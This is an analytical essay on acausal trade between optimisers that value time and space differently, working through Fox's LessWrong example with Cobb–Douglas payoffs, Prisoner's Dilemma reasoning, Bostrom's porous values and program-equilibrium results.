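# Gains from trade between optimisers that value time and space differently, and when acausal exchange of resources pays

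## Who are the two optimisers, and what could they exchange?

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that can neither communicate with nor affect one another. Each predicts what the other would want and provides it, expecting that the other does the same. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its values and beliefs. It grew out of a puzzle about two players who have one chance to cooperate and can't talk beforehand.

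*Acausal Trade*, an article in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with a toy example of two computer programs and two resources. Joshua Fox (2012) wrote most of the article, and other members have edited it since. One program gets most of its value from time and the other from space, but either may be in a world rich in the resource it values less. Each might do better, on average, by giving such a world over to the other. The example is only a few short paragraphs long and omits important details.

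### The example

The setup has two utility functions, T and S. A utility function assigns a number to every way things could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better by its own standard. T gains most from time, S gains most from space, and no other resources exist. T's agent and S's agent are optimisers, programs that each choose actions to maximise the expected value of their own function. Saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying that its utility function ranks that outcome higher.

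Fox supposes that an agent has some probability of starting in a world with abundant time and, if it doesn't, some probability of starting in one with abundant space. T's agent can achieve only a little for T in a space-rich world, where S's agent could achieve a great deal for S. The reverse holds in a time-rich world.

Fox then asks which program would be best for T. To keep human psychology out of it, he puts the question as one about text: which string of LISP (a long-established programming language) would give T its highest expected value? The expected value of T is the average of T over all the possible situations, each weighted by its probability:

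E[T | p, q] = Σ P(w) · T(w, p, q)

Here p is the program that serves T, q is the program that serves S, and w runs over the possible arrangements of who starts where. Fox writes the problem as "argmax T", meaning the p that makes this average largest. He calls the choice of program "timeless" because it involves comparing all possible strings and happens at no particular moment in any agent's life.

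The same string has to serve in every world where it might start, so choosing a string amounts to choosing a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what to do in each situation. One policy for T's agent is "pursue T everywhere". Another is "pursue T in a time-rich world, and run S's agent in a space-rich world". The second is a trading policy, and Fox suggests it may be the better of the two.

Fox's notation omits the q in the formula, and the omission matters. If T's agent hands over a space-rich world, this alone lowers T. The compensation must come from what S's agent does elsewhere, so the best program for T can't be determined without knowing something about the program for S, whose choice depends in turn on T's. Fox acknowledges this only in his condition that the trade happens if each agent concludes that the optimum occurs when the other has the "trading" feature, but he doesn't show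 that they would conclude this. His wording also leaves it unclear whether both agents run, each in its own world, or whether chance may start only one of them. In the simplest case, both agents run and both are misplaced.

### Exchange without shipment

T's agent, if misplaced, has space to spare and would like time, but unlike an ordinary trader it cannot send its surplus anywhere. Fox lists several kinds of separation that would prevent such a transfer. In the milder cases, the agents may just not know each other's location, or one may live in the other's future, so that influence can run only one way. Other separations are absolute. The agents may lie outside each other's light cones, so far apart that no signal can pass between them even at the speed of light. They may inhabit different branches of an Everett multiverse, the picture of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome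 of a measurement occurs in its own branch. Or they may belong to different possible worlds, only one of which is actual, so that one of the agents never exists.

Each agent can change how its own world is used. T's agent devotes its space-rich world to S, and S's agent devotes its time-rich world to T, without anything passing between the worlds. A convenient way to do this is to run the other agent. In a short forum exchange titled *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?*, one participant pointed out that an agent here is just an algorithm, so "paying" it may well mean running it.

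The opening post in the same exchange proposed that humanity should simulate agents that would value being simulated and would simulate us in return. A reply corrected this, saying that we should give another agent what it wants if it would give us what we want under other conditions. Being run has no value to S in itself. S's agent is the program best suited to turning space into S, and T's agent could in principle do that work instead. The two agents also don't keep starting each other, because once T's agent starts S's agent in a space-rich world, S's agent follows its policy of pursuing S there.

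### Caring about a world one never reaches

Fox uses human cases to answer the objection that goods produced in another universe, and never sent here, benefit nobody here. People care about the suffering of strangers in faraway countries, and they wish that people long dead had not suffered. News that someone has destroyed a valuable archaeological artefact can upset a reader who has also seen reports that it never existed. Some people grow attached to characters in novels.

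These cases show that a mind can have preferences about things beyond its reach. They are weaker evidence of how much anyone would give up for such things, since people can regret the past or care about a fictional character without having to give anything up. But the strength of human feeling hardly matters for the two optimisers, because a utility function is a rule for assigning numbers, and the rule can depend on any facts, including facts about places where the program never runs.

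A utility function may also leave out what happens in other worlds, and then there is no trade. Suppose T counts only what happens in the world where T's agent first started. S's agent can then do nothing to increase T, so a misplaced T's agent should keep its space-rich world and use it as well as it can. Trade is possible if T also counts time well used in the partner's world. It is also possible if T counts only what running copies of T's agent achieve, because T would still gain when S's agent started such a copy in a time-rich world. The reply to the sceptic therefore works only for some utility functions, and the example has to assume that S and T are among them.

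### The Prisoner's Dilemma behind the example

Two misplaced agents with utility functions of that sort face a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, credits Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation with discovering the problem in 1950, and Albert Tucker with naming it. Two players choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In one version, mutual cooperation pays $3 each and mutual defection $1 each, while a lone defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

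A misplaced agent cooperates by running the other agent and defects by keeping its world. Keeping it yields a little extra utility whatever the partner does, but if both agents keep their worlds, each misses the much larger amount that the other could have produced for it. Two agents that consider only what their own acts cause will both keep their worlds.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who then wrote a column for *Scientific American*, thought that this reasoning stopped too early. He argued in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) that if reason alone determines what to do, it determines the same choice for everyone in the same position, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Ideal reasoners will therefore either all cooperate or all defect, and each of them prefers that all cooperate. He held that this remains true even when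 the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table. My choice can't alter those answers, but I can infer them from it because the others have already followed the same logic. He called reasoners "superrational" if they are rational, rely on one another's rationality, rely on one another to do so, and so on.

Hofstadter also tested the idea on twenty friends. Each sent him one letter, C or D, which counted as that person's move against all nineteen others. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57 and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Even some of the cooperators had other reasons, since one had tossed a coin and another did not want to go on record as a defector. The result does not refute a claim about ideal reasoners, but it does show that the claim depends heavily on their being ideal,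 because these clever people faced the same problem and chose differently. Demski notes in an encyclopaedia entry on superrationality that Hofstadter never developed his intuition into a full theory.

Another of Hofstadter's puzzles is closer to the case of T and S. Twenty people may each ask for a billion dollars, and the money is paid only if exactly one asks. If all twenty do the same thing, nobody gets anything. Hofstadter answers that each should ask with a probability of one in twenty, so that they all follow one rule but can act differently. T's and S's agents would likewise share a rule ("if misplaced, run the other agent") while doing different things.

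In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) extended this idea to a place he could not reach. He imagined a perfectly symmetrical universe in which a mirror-image double does whatever he does. If he wants a bird dead in the other half, he need only throw a stone in his own. He called this "quasi-causing", because his throw guarantees that the double throws but does not move the double's arm. He thought the lesson also held for an imperfect replica, such as a computer model that matched his choices 92% of the time. Leslie was arguing against David Lewis, and their disagreement is still the main one about acausal trade. Lewis had noticed the same parallels but concluded that a player is better off defecting however alike the two may be, because the partner will have defected or not in either case.

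Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, took Hofstadter's side and tried to explain why it is right. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as arguably a form of Newcomb's Problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave a second, smaller prize alone. He holds that a choice should depend on what would be the case if one acted in a certain way, which can include things that the act doesn't cause. Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, applied the idea to two competent players. He argued that if I, as a correct solver of this problem, were to cooperate, then cooperating is what correct solvers do, so my opponent, who is also a correct solver, would cooperate too. He acknowledged that he had no finished theory of the "would be" relation and knew of no satisfactory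 treatment of players who are less than perfectly rational. Clark, in a review of *Good and Real*, admitted that he did not find the argument intuitive on a first pass.

Both men relied on the players being alike. Fox's new step in the wiki article is to drop that requirement. His agents may differ in design and in utility function, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists, as long as each can predict the other well. Whether prediction is enough was disputed from early on. In the forum exchange about "paying" an agent by running it, a critic objected that two such different agents have no reason to think themselves similar enough to cooperate. He added that if they can instead verify compliance, it is misleading to call the arrangement acausal.

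When LessWrong's administrators reposted the article in September 2020 as one of the wiki's neglected gems, a reader called it "confusing/insufficiently explained" and full of dubious assertions. The same reader later softened this, acknowledging that the piece was well organised and that a wiki entry may lack the space to explain things in detail. The first complaint seems fair for the time-and-space example, which has no numbers or proof to support its central step, that each agent would find the trading policy best.

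### What "time" and "space" might mean

Fox does not define time or space, and his text allows two readings. Since the agents are programs, time could be the number of steps a computer runs before it shuts down, and space its amount of memory. T might then value a very long chain of operations that fits in a small memory, and S the largest structure that a computer holds at once. But Fox also mentions a "space-rich universe", which suggests that the resources are physical, with time being how long a universe lasts and space how big it is. In that case, T might value the number of years a single garden survives, and S the number of gardens that exist at one moment.

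On the computing reading, T's agent hands over a world just by giving S's agent its processor and memory to run the program. On the physical reading, S's agent also needs control over matter and energy to plant its gardens.

Neither resource is much use without the other, at least inside a computer. A deterministic machine with n bits of memory and no other storage has at most 2ⁿ distinct states, so after 2ⁿ steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat itself. A machine that fills one memory cell per step can fill at most a thousand cells in a thousand steps. Fox's statement that time is "most valuable" to T is therefore best read literally. Space has some value to T as well, because a world with plenty of time but no memory would be useless to any agent, including T's.

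The computing reading seems to conflict with another of Fox's assumptions, that computing power is unlimited. If agents had unlimited steps and memory wherever they started, no world would be short of anything, no agent would be misplaced, and there would be nothing to exchange. The assumption makes better sense as a remark about the search for the best program, because it comes directly after Fox describes that search as a comparison of all possible strings of LISP, which no real computer could complete. We can then suppose that the search has unlimited computing power, while the winning program has only the steps and memory available in its world.

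This removes the contradiction, but it leaves a practical question about where the reasoning happens. A misplaced agent needs some basis for predicting its partner's behaviour before it gives its world away, and prediction takes computation. T's agent in a space-rich world has too few steps to deliberate for long. Either the search has already written the conclusion into the program, or the agent has to reach it in the little time it has.

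## Why do different valuations of time and space create gains from exchange?

An agent gains from an exchange if what it gets adds more to its utility than what it gives up. Economists compare the two using the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one resource an agent could give up for a little more of another without being worse off. Suppose T's agent could give up four units of space for one more unit of time without loss, while S's agent could give up one unit of time for a quarter of a unit of space without loss. If S's agent gives T's agent a unit of time for more than a quarter of a unit of space but less than four units, both gain. Further small trades benefit both agents until their marginal rates of substitution are equal.

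### A worked example

Fox gave no numbers, but a simple pair of functions can supply them. Let a program with t units of time and s units of space in some world achieve

U_T = t^0.8 · s^0.2 if it pursues T, and U_S = t^0.2 · s^0.8 if it pursues S.

Economists call this the Cobb–Douglas form. Each function is zero if either resource is missing, and doubling both resources doubles the utility. T's marginal rate of substitution is 4s/t units of space per unit of time, and S's is s/(4t). If either agent could buy time and space, it would spend 80% of its budget on the resource it weights more heavily and 20% on the other, whatever the prices. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a research note on how people might pool resources in the far future, mentions that preferences with fixed spending shares can also model human spending today.

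Let utility also be additive, so that T's total is the sum of what programs achieve for T in the two worlds. The table compares four starting positions, with each world written as (time, space).

| World of T's agent | World of S's agent | Alone: T, S | Exchange | After exchange: T, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | (8, 2) | 2.64, 2.64 | Each runs the other agent | 6.06, 6.06 |
| (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 5.00, 5.00 | In each world, T's program gets (4, 1) and S's gets (1, 4) | 6.06, 6.06 |
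| (8, 2) | (8, 2) | 6.06, 2.64 | In each world, T's program gets (7, 0.5) and S's gets (1, 1.5) | 8.26, 2.77 |
| (8, 2) | (2, 8) | 6.06, 6.06 | None | 6.06, 6.06 |

The first row is Fox's case, in which both agents are misplaced. At (2, 8), T's agent could give up space at a rate of 16 units for one unit of time. S's agent, at (8, 2), could give up time for space at the same rate. If each agent runs the other, both utilities more than double.

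In the second row, the two worlds are identical and balanced, so neither agent is misplaced and swapping worlds would change nothing. The agents still gain about 21% from trade because their tastes are complementary, meaning each most wants what the other can best spare. At (4, 1) and (1, 4), both marginal rates equal one, so no further trade would help. The gains therefore have two sources, misplacement and complementary tastes, and either is enough on its own.

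In the third row, both agents start in time-rich worlds, so only S's agent is misplaced, and T's agent has no space-rich world to offer in return. Under the simple trading policy, S's agent would give and get nothing back. But the two can still trade by dividing each world, with T's program taking most of the time and S's program most of the space. The shares in the table are one of many divisions that benefit both.

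Handing over a whole world is therefore a special case. With these two functions, it maximises combined utility when one resource is at least four times as plentiful as the other. In a world of (3, 7), where the resources are more balanced, giving everything to S's program yields a combined utility of 5.91, but letting T's program keep about (1.3, 0.3) raises it to 6.06.

The table also assumes that two programs can't use the same unit of time or space, so it understates the gain from sharing, both on a computer and on the physical reading. On a single processor, the programs must divide the steps between them, but each could use all the memory during its own turn, as long as neither needs its data to survive the other's turn. In the second row, T's program could then have (4, 5) in each world and S's (1, 5), for totals of 8.36 and 7.25. On the physical reading, two gardens can grow side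 by side for the full life of a universe, so sharing the space doesn't shorten the time each one gets.

### Comparative advantage

The first row also illustrates comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it forgoes less of the alternative to make it than other producers do. Here, the worlds are the producers. The space-rich world can yield 2.64 for T or 6.06 for S, so producing each unit of T there means forgoing about 2.3 units of S. In the time-rich world, it means forgoing only about 0.44 units of S, so it makes sense to produce T there.

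This remains true if one world is better at everything. Suppose T's agent has a space-rich world ten times as large, (20, 80), and S's agent still has (8, 2). The large world could yield 26.4 for T or 60.6 for S, more than the small one could yield for either. Swapping whole worlds would now reduce T from 26.4 to 6.06. But S's agent can trade its entire world for a slice of the large one. If T's agent gives up a tenth, T rises to 29.8 and S rises from 2.64 to 6.06. Any slice between about 4% and 23% benefits both, and where they should settle in that range is a separate bargaining question.

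Forethought considers two people who each own a galaxy, have utility proportional to what they get, and look for hybrid goods that serve both sets of values. Even if each got almost everything they could want from both galaxies, trade would only double the value each gets. The misplaced agents gain more, a factor of 2.3, because each starts with a world that suits it badly. If the abundant resource is r times as plentiful as the scarce one, having each agent run the other multiplies utility by r^0.6, which is about 16 when r is 100. At least with these functions, the gains from complementary tastes in balanced worlds are modest by comparison.

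### What exchange without shipping cannot do

In the first row, the agents lose nothing by being unable to ship resources, because (8, 2) happens to be the mixture that T's program would choose if it could draw on both worlds.

Being unable to ship resources does leave the agents worse off when their worlds are more lopsided. With (1, 9) and (9, 1), each agent gets 1.55 alone and 5.80 by running the other's program, but could reach 6.06 if they could ship resources. With (0, 10) and (10, 0), each gets nothing alone or by exchange, since every program needs some of both resources, while shipping would still bring them to 6.06. As the worlds approach this extreme, the ratio of what each agent gets by exchange to what it gets alone becomes very large, but the gain itself shrinks towards zero.

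Gains from exchange between worlds also depend on whether a trader's utility adds up across them. Two plots of (4, 1) in different worlds are worth as much to T as a single plot of (8, 2), but only because T is a sum and doubling both resources doubles it. If T counted just the longest unbroken computation anywhere, two runs of four units would never equal one run of eight. In a LessWrong post from his 2017 series on acausal trade, the researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a purer case, a utility function that counts the nodes in a network where every node stores every other node's name. A nearby partner could extend the network, but a partner in another universe could only build a second one, whose nodes would not store the names in the first.

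### Replacing one resource with the other

T's agent would need a partner less if it could turn spare space into time. Suppose it can convert each unit of space into k units of time, and S's agent can convert time into space at the same rate. A misplaced agent on its own gets 2.64 without conversion, 3.20 with k = 1/4 and 4.18 with k = 1/2. With k = 1, it can turn (2, 8) into (8, 2) and get 6.06 by itself, so it has nothing to gain from exchange.

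Parallel computing is the obvious way to use more space to save time. One processor needs about a million steps to add up a million numbers, but half a million processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in twenty rounds. Extra processors don't help when each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, if a program must scramble a number a million times in succession, each scramble can't start until the previous one is finished.

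Many computations fall between these extremes, and mathematicians can guarantee only small savings that apply to all of them. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, reviews a result by Paterson and Valiant on circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Any circuit with s gates has an equivalent whose longest chain of gates is on the order of s/log s. For a million gates, that shortens the chain by a factor of about twenty, ignoring constants. A misplaced T's agent can't count on much more than this unless its task divides well into parallel parts. Parallel hardware doesn't help at all if T values the number of successive steps for its own sake rather than the answers they produce.

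S's agent in a time-rich world has the opposite problem, and a recent result bears on it. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, proved that any yes-or-no problem that a multitape Turing machine can solve in t steps can also be solved in space proportional to at most √(t log t), provided t is at least the length of the input. A multitape Turing machine is a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes on several tapes. The previous best general bound, which Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant found in 1975, was t/log t. For a million steps, again ignoring constants, the old bound is about 50,000 memory cells and the new one is about 4,500.

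Williams cuts the long computation into blocks of b steps. Each block depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks, so the whole computation can be laid out as a tree with the final block at its root. The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores intermediate results at every level, which saves no space. James Cook and Ian Mertz had recently found a way to reuse the same memory at each level, so the space required is roughly b, plus (t/b) · log b to keep track of the position in the tree. Longer blocks raise the first term and lower the second. The two terms balance when b is about √(t log t), which gives the theorem.

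The new simulation saves memory but takes many more steps than the original computation. The underlying intuition, as Lance Fortnow puts it in BLOG@CACM's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, is that a computer can reuse memory but not time. One operation in the Cook–Mertz method takes time exponential in the block length, which for the million-step example suggests a number of steps with more than a thousand digits. Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025) describes practical applications as unlikely. Williams leaves open whether a smaller saving of space is possible with a tolerable increase in time. He also doesn't know how to extend the theorem to general random-access machines, which can jump to any memory address and are closer to real computers.

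The theorem doesn't help T's agent, because it gives no way to save steps by using more memory. One of its corollaries is that, for any space limit s (at least the length of the input) and any ε above zero, there are problems that a multitape machine can solve within that space but not in s^(2−ε) steps. Extra memory therefore can't always make up for a shortage of steps on such a machine. The corollary is far too weak to settle whether P equals PSPACE, which asks whether every problem solvable in a reasonable amount of memory is also solvable in a reasonable amount of time.

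The two agents in the example may therefore have unequal fallbacks without trade. If S values the answer to a large computation, its agent might be able to do that computation in a cramped world, given an exponentially long time. If S instead values a large structure that fills memory all at once, Williams's theorem doesn't help its agent either, and the agent has as much reason to trade as before.

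### Which utility functions leave room for exchange?

T and S were chosen to make trade easy. Armstrong's LessWrong series starts from a more general case, with agents in separate rooms who never meet. Each agent exists with some probability and can act only in its own room, where it can lower its own utility to raise another agent's. How much agents can offer each other depends heavily on the shape of their utility functions.

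Optimisers with additive value functions are the easiest to trade with. A partner only has to make more of the thing they value, and each unit counts the same however many exist elsewhere. Uncertainty about the number of partners doesn't matter, since a one-in-ten chance of ten partners is worth as much as one certain partner.

An agent whose utility has diminishing returns should give up less in exchange for help that may duplicate what others already provide. Armstrong's example is a utility function that counts unique flourishing humans, so extra copies of the same person add little or nothing. If utility is the square root of the number of partners who help, a one-in-ten chance of ten partners is worth only about a third as much as one certain partner.

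Armstrong considers average-type functions almost impossible to trade with. Suppose T were the average achievement across all worlds where someone pursues T, and a thousand such worlds already achieve 6.06. If S's agent devotes another time-rich world to T, the average stays at 6.06 and T gains nothing. T's agent in a world poorly suited to T would achieve only 2.64 and lower the average, so it should stop pursuing T even if it gets nothing in return. The two-world case is an exception because the partner's world is the only good one and can raise the average from 2.64 to 6.06.

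Some functions are directly opposed, which Armstrong defines as each agent preferring that its partner pursue nothing rather than any mixture of the two goals. If S increases with the number of gardens and another function decreases with it, neither agent can make something that pleases both, and the most they can offer each other is to hold back. The agents maximising T and S compete for resources, but neither loses anything merely because the other succeeds.

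At one extreme, utility functions hardly compete at all. One of Armstrong's agents likes staples, another likes green things, and both are happy to make green staples. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, an essay on cooperation across the multiverse, uses "benefitability" to mean how easily others can create value for a given value system.

A designer can even choose a utility function that others can satisfy with few resources. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, a draft on choosing goals for a future AI, calls such values "porous" because, like a sponge, they extend over a large volume and leave most of it free. His example is an AI that wants at least one "cookie", which might be a particular one-megabyte file, in every Hubble volume, a region about the size of the observable universe. No AI can put cookies in regions it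 can't reach, but any advanced AI can make one where it is, using few resources. An AI with this goal can therefore gain a great deal from others while each of them gives up little.

Bostrom combines the porous value with an ordinary one. Ignoring a tiny extra term, total utility is U₁(1 + γU₂) when the ordinary utility U₁ is not negative. U₂ is the fraction of other AIs that make a cookie, which is a small file. In one example, an AI owns 10¹¹ galaxies, U₁ is proportional to the number it keeps, and γ is 0.1. If trade raises U₂ from zero to 1%, total utility rises by 0.1%, so the AI should be willing to give up as many as about 10⁸ galaxies in exchange for these small files. Bostrom's own figure is 10⁹, which appears to be too high by a factor of ten.

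The surplus is easier to lose than one would expect from these figures. If very many AIs make cookies in the hope of a share, each share shrinks towards the resources needed to make a cookie, and making cookies uses up the whole gain. To prevent this, Bostrom proposes counting only a fixed number of the nearest AIs. He also notes that an AI may decline to give anything in return if its cookies will exist anyway, which is the general free-rider problem.

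T is not porous, because satisfying it takes most of a world's time. A modified T that counted only the worlds in which one small clock runs until the end would be porous. S's agent could satisfy this modified T with a few memory cells and an occasional processor step, and might receive almost an entire space-rich world in return.

### Wanting time and space in particular places

Utility functions can also differ in how they value the time and location of resources, rather than the amount. Bostrom points out that an AI which values things more the earlier they exist would be especially keen to trade with AIs that arose before it. It can't build anything in the past, so it would offer extra resources to those that could. A preference for later things gives much less reason to trade, because the AI can save its resources and wait. He warns that ordinary exponential discounting would make the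 AI obsessed with improbable scenarios in which something gets built extraordinarily early.

The essay *Stratified Utopia* applies a similar idea to human values. Everyday values, such as raising children or preserving a sacred site, can be satisfied with a modest amount of resources near Earth and in the near future. More exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are better satisfied the more resources they get, wherever and whenever those resources are. Giving everyday values 1% of the cosmos and exotic values the other 99% might satisfy each about 99% as well as giving it everything. Markets and two standard formulas for fair bargaining would tend towards this division, because under each of them a party gives up what it values less.

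As in the second row of the table, the gain comes from complementary tastes, but here the tastes differ over location rather than quantity. The gain lasts only while they differ. If the side with everyday values came to care about distant galaxies too, the two sides would compete for the same thing. The essay gives the whole outcome only about a 5% chance.

### Should whole universes specialise?

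In an April 2026 web forum post, Stein-Perlman extended comparative advantage from two toy worlds to everything that exists. Suppose someone's utility rises in proportion to the number of "widgets", and our universe is only moderately suited to producing them. Other universes, perhaps with different physics, may yield far more widgets from the same resources. Ours may be unusually well suited to producing something else, which he calls "diamonds". A mature civilisation could simulate other universes to learn what their inhabitants value, fill its own with diamonds, and expect agents elsewhere to produce widgets. He concludes that if acausal cooperation works, our universe will mostly contain whatever it is best suited to producing, whoever controls it.

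The trade need not be one-to-one. Agents that make diamonds earn a kind of credit with all agents that value diamonds, and can benefit from it anywhere in the multiverse. Competition would also limit what anyone could charge. If a distant agent would pay a great deal for a certain pattern drawn somewhere in our universe, many agents here could draw it, so the price would fall to the cost of drawing it.

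Stein-Perlman expects most of the gain to come from differences between universes rather than from compromise goods that please several parties at once. The worked example supports this for very lopsided worlds, since a ratio of a hundred to one multiplied utility by 16, while complementary tastes in balanced worlds added only 21%. But that ratio is an assumption, and nobody has shown that real universes differ so much in what they can produce. Nor has anyone shown that their inhabitants want different enough things, and there would be nothing to trade if every civilisation ended up with the same values.

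Real goals are also harder to match. The LessWrong wiki article acknowledges that they may need a complex mix of resources, so an agent can't be confident that any particular suitable partner exists. It proposes that the agent do favours for many possible partners, weighting each favour by the probability that the partner exists.

Stein-Perlman cautions that a market may be the wrong model, because the cooperators might instead adopt a single aggregate utility function and all pursue that. Comparative advantage may then not matter, especially if the aggregate is roughly linear. Each agent would choose the use of its own universe that adds most to aggregate utility.

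If the two misplaced agents both maximise T + S, the space-rich world goes to S and the time-rich world to T, just as in a swap. But with the larger space-rich world of (20, 80), maximising T + S would still give that whole world to S, reducing T from 26.4 to 6.06, whereas T's agent would trade away at most 23% of it. T's agent has no reason to accept such a loss, so an aggregate function meant to replace the market must weight T and S so that both can gain.

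## Does an optimiser that trades score higher than one that does not?

A misplaced agent that gives its world away is certain to lose the use of it but may get nothing in return. Its partner may keep its own world, or may have started in a world that suits it and have nothing to give. Whether trading raises the agent's average score depends on how often each case occurs. This is easy to work out with simpler numbers than the Cobb–Douglas ones.

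### The payoff table

Suppose a world yields 1 to the utility function it suits and 0.1 to the other. Suppose also that both agents exist, that each has an even chance of being in a world that suits the other, and that utility is additive. With the functions used above, the ratio would be ten to one in worlds where one resource is about 46 times as plentiful as the other.

T's score is the sum of what it gets from two worlds. In its own agent's world, T gets 1 half the time. The other half, it gets 0.1 if the agent keeps the world and nothing if the agent runs S's agent instead. T therefore averages 0.55 from this world without trading and 0.50 with it. In the partner's world, T gets 1 if S's agent is misplaced and trades, and nothing otherwise. S's agent is misplaced half the time, so its trading adds 0.50 to T's score on average. The same figures apply to S.

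| | S's agent trades | S's agent does not trade |
|---|---|---|
| T's agent trades | T 1.00, S 1.00 | T 0.50, S 1.05 |
| T's agent does not trade | T 1.05, S 0.50 | T 0.55, S 0.55 |

These scores are averages over four equally likely arrangements. Trading improves the average, but single outcomes can be far less equal. If both worlds are time-rich and both agents trade, T gets 2 and S gets nothing, although S could have had 0.1 by keeping its agent's world.

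The table is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 1.05 for a lone defector, 1.00 for mutual cooperation, 0.55 for mutual defection and 0.50 for a lone cooperator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a special case that fits T and S closely. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to give theirs away to the other. In such an exchange game, giving and receiving each change a player's payoff by a fixed amount, whether or not the other happens. T's agent likewise loses 0.05 by trading and gains 0.50 if its partner trades.

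### Is the best program for T a trading one?

We can fix S's program and vary T's to test Fox's suggestion that the best string of LISP for T is one that trades. T gets 1.00 by trading and 1.05 by not trading if S's program trades unconditionally, and 0.50 and 0.55 if S's program never trades. No other string does better than not trading, because T's program affects only what happens in T's own world, and what T gets from S's world is a constant. In both cases, the search over all strings therefore returns a program that doesn't trade.

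The result also holds for more than two agents. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies any number of agents in causally disconnected parts of a large universe. Each knows its own values and situation but can only assign probabilities to the others'. He proves that if utility is additive and the agents choose independently, then in every equilibrium each agent does what is best for its own values in its own part of the universe. This is because the other agents' contributions form a separate sum, which cancels out when an agent compares two of its own actions.

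Treutlein shows that this result holds even for an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about others, if the choices are statistically independent. The agent's choice then provides no evidence about what the others choose.

So the best program trades only if S's behaviour depends on T's. If S's agent trades exactly when T's agent does, T's program scores 1.00 by trading and 0.55 by not trading, so it should trade.

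"Best" now means best against a particular partner. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes Tennenholtz's notion of a program equilibrium, in which two programs can read each other's source code and replacing either one would lower that side's expected payoff. Two unconditional traders fail this test, because replacing either with a program that keeps its world raises that side's score by 0.05. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself pass. T's and S's programs can't be exact copies if they pursue different goals, but *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) constructs programs that cooperate based on a proof and don't need to be copies.

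Conditional programs still don't give Fox a single best string. The philosopher Peter Danielson built two that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A constrained maximiser, an idea it credits to David Gauthier, cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return. A reciprocal cooperator also requires that the other player would defect if it did not cooperate itself, so it takes advantage of players who cooperate with everyone. Combining Danielson's results with the payoffs above gives these scores for T:

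| T's program | S's always trades | S's never trades | S's is a constrained maximiser | S's is a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trades | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Never trades | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Constrained maximiser | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 1.05 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the other three against every partner in the table. But S could also run a program that refuses to trade with anything that exploits unconditional traders. Against that partner, the constrained maximiser gets 1.00 and the reciprocal cooperator gets 0.55.

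The encyclopaedia entry goes further and calls it senseless to compare a program with all possible alternatives when any two programs can meet. Some pairs never reach a decision, for example if one program tries to match the other's move and the other tries to do the opposite. Fox's question can't be answered without the probability of each partner program, which he doesn't give.

The LessWrong article nearly makes this point when it applies the same test to ordinary trade. The test is which algorithm has the highest expected value across all possible environments, including those in which others have made threats and promises. A program that keeps its word might do best in such environments because other people find out what sort of program it is and treat it accordingly. T's agent needs S's agent to respond to it similarly, but without any contact.

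### The argument from symmetry

The wiki article argues that mutual trade can be expected even if neither agent can read or simulate the other, as long as each knows that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain utility function and a use for resources. If one agent could reach its optimum by defecting, then by symmetry so could the other, and both would defect and do worse. The article concludes that mutual cooperation is optimal "under certain assumptions", which it doesn't specify.

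The argument doesn't work as it stands. It starts by supposing that each agent does best by defecting and arrives at 0.55 each, which is less than 1.00 each. That is the usual result of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it doesn't contradict the supposition.

The argument also needs the premise that the two agents' choices must match. That rules out the cells in which only one agent trades, leaving a score of 1.00 if both trade and 0.55 if neither does, so trading is better. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended an argument of this kind in 1977 and 1985. *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) describes it as an attempt to show that cooperation is rationally required under certain conditions. The game theorist Ken Binmore later published an extended rebuttal.

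The two agents' choices will match if the problem has exactly one correct answer and both are sure to find it. But being in the same position doesn't guarantee that there is only one. Treutlein's model illustrates this using dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about how the players' actions are correlated, under which every action that a player might actually take has the highest expected utility, given that the player takes it.

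Mutual trade qualifies. Both agents can believe that they will almost certainly both trade, with a tiny probability that neither will. If T's agent then considered keeping its world, it would have to conclude that S's agent was keeping its world too, and it would expect 0.55 instead of 1.00.

Mutual refusal to trade is also a dependency equilibrium, because the agents can just as consistently believe that their choices are independent. Treutlein proves that the same is true of any definite plan that leaves every agent at least as well off as not trading, and there may be a great many such plans. The concept therefore allows trade but gives the agents no reason to expect it, and symmetry alone doesn't determine which beliefs they should hold.

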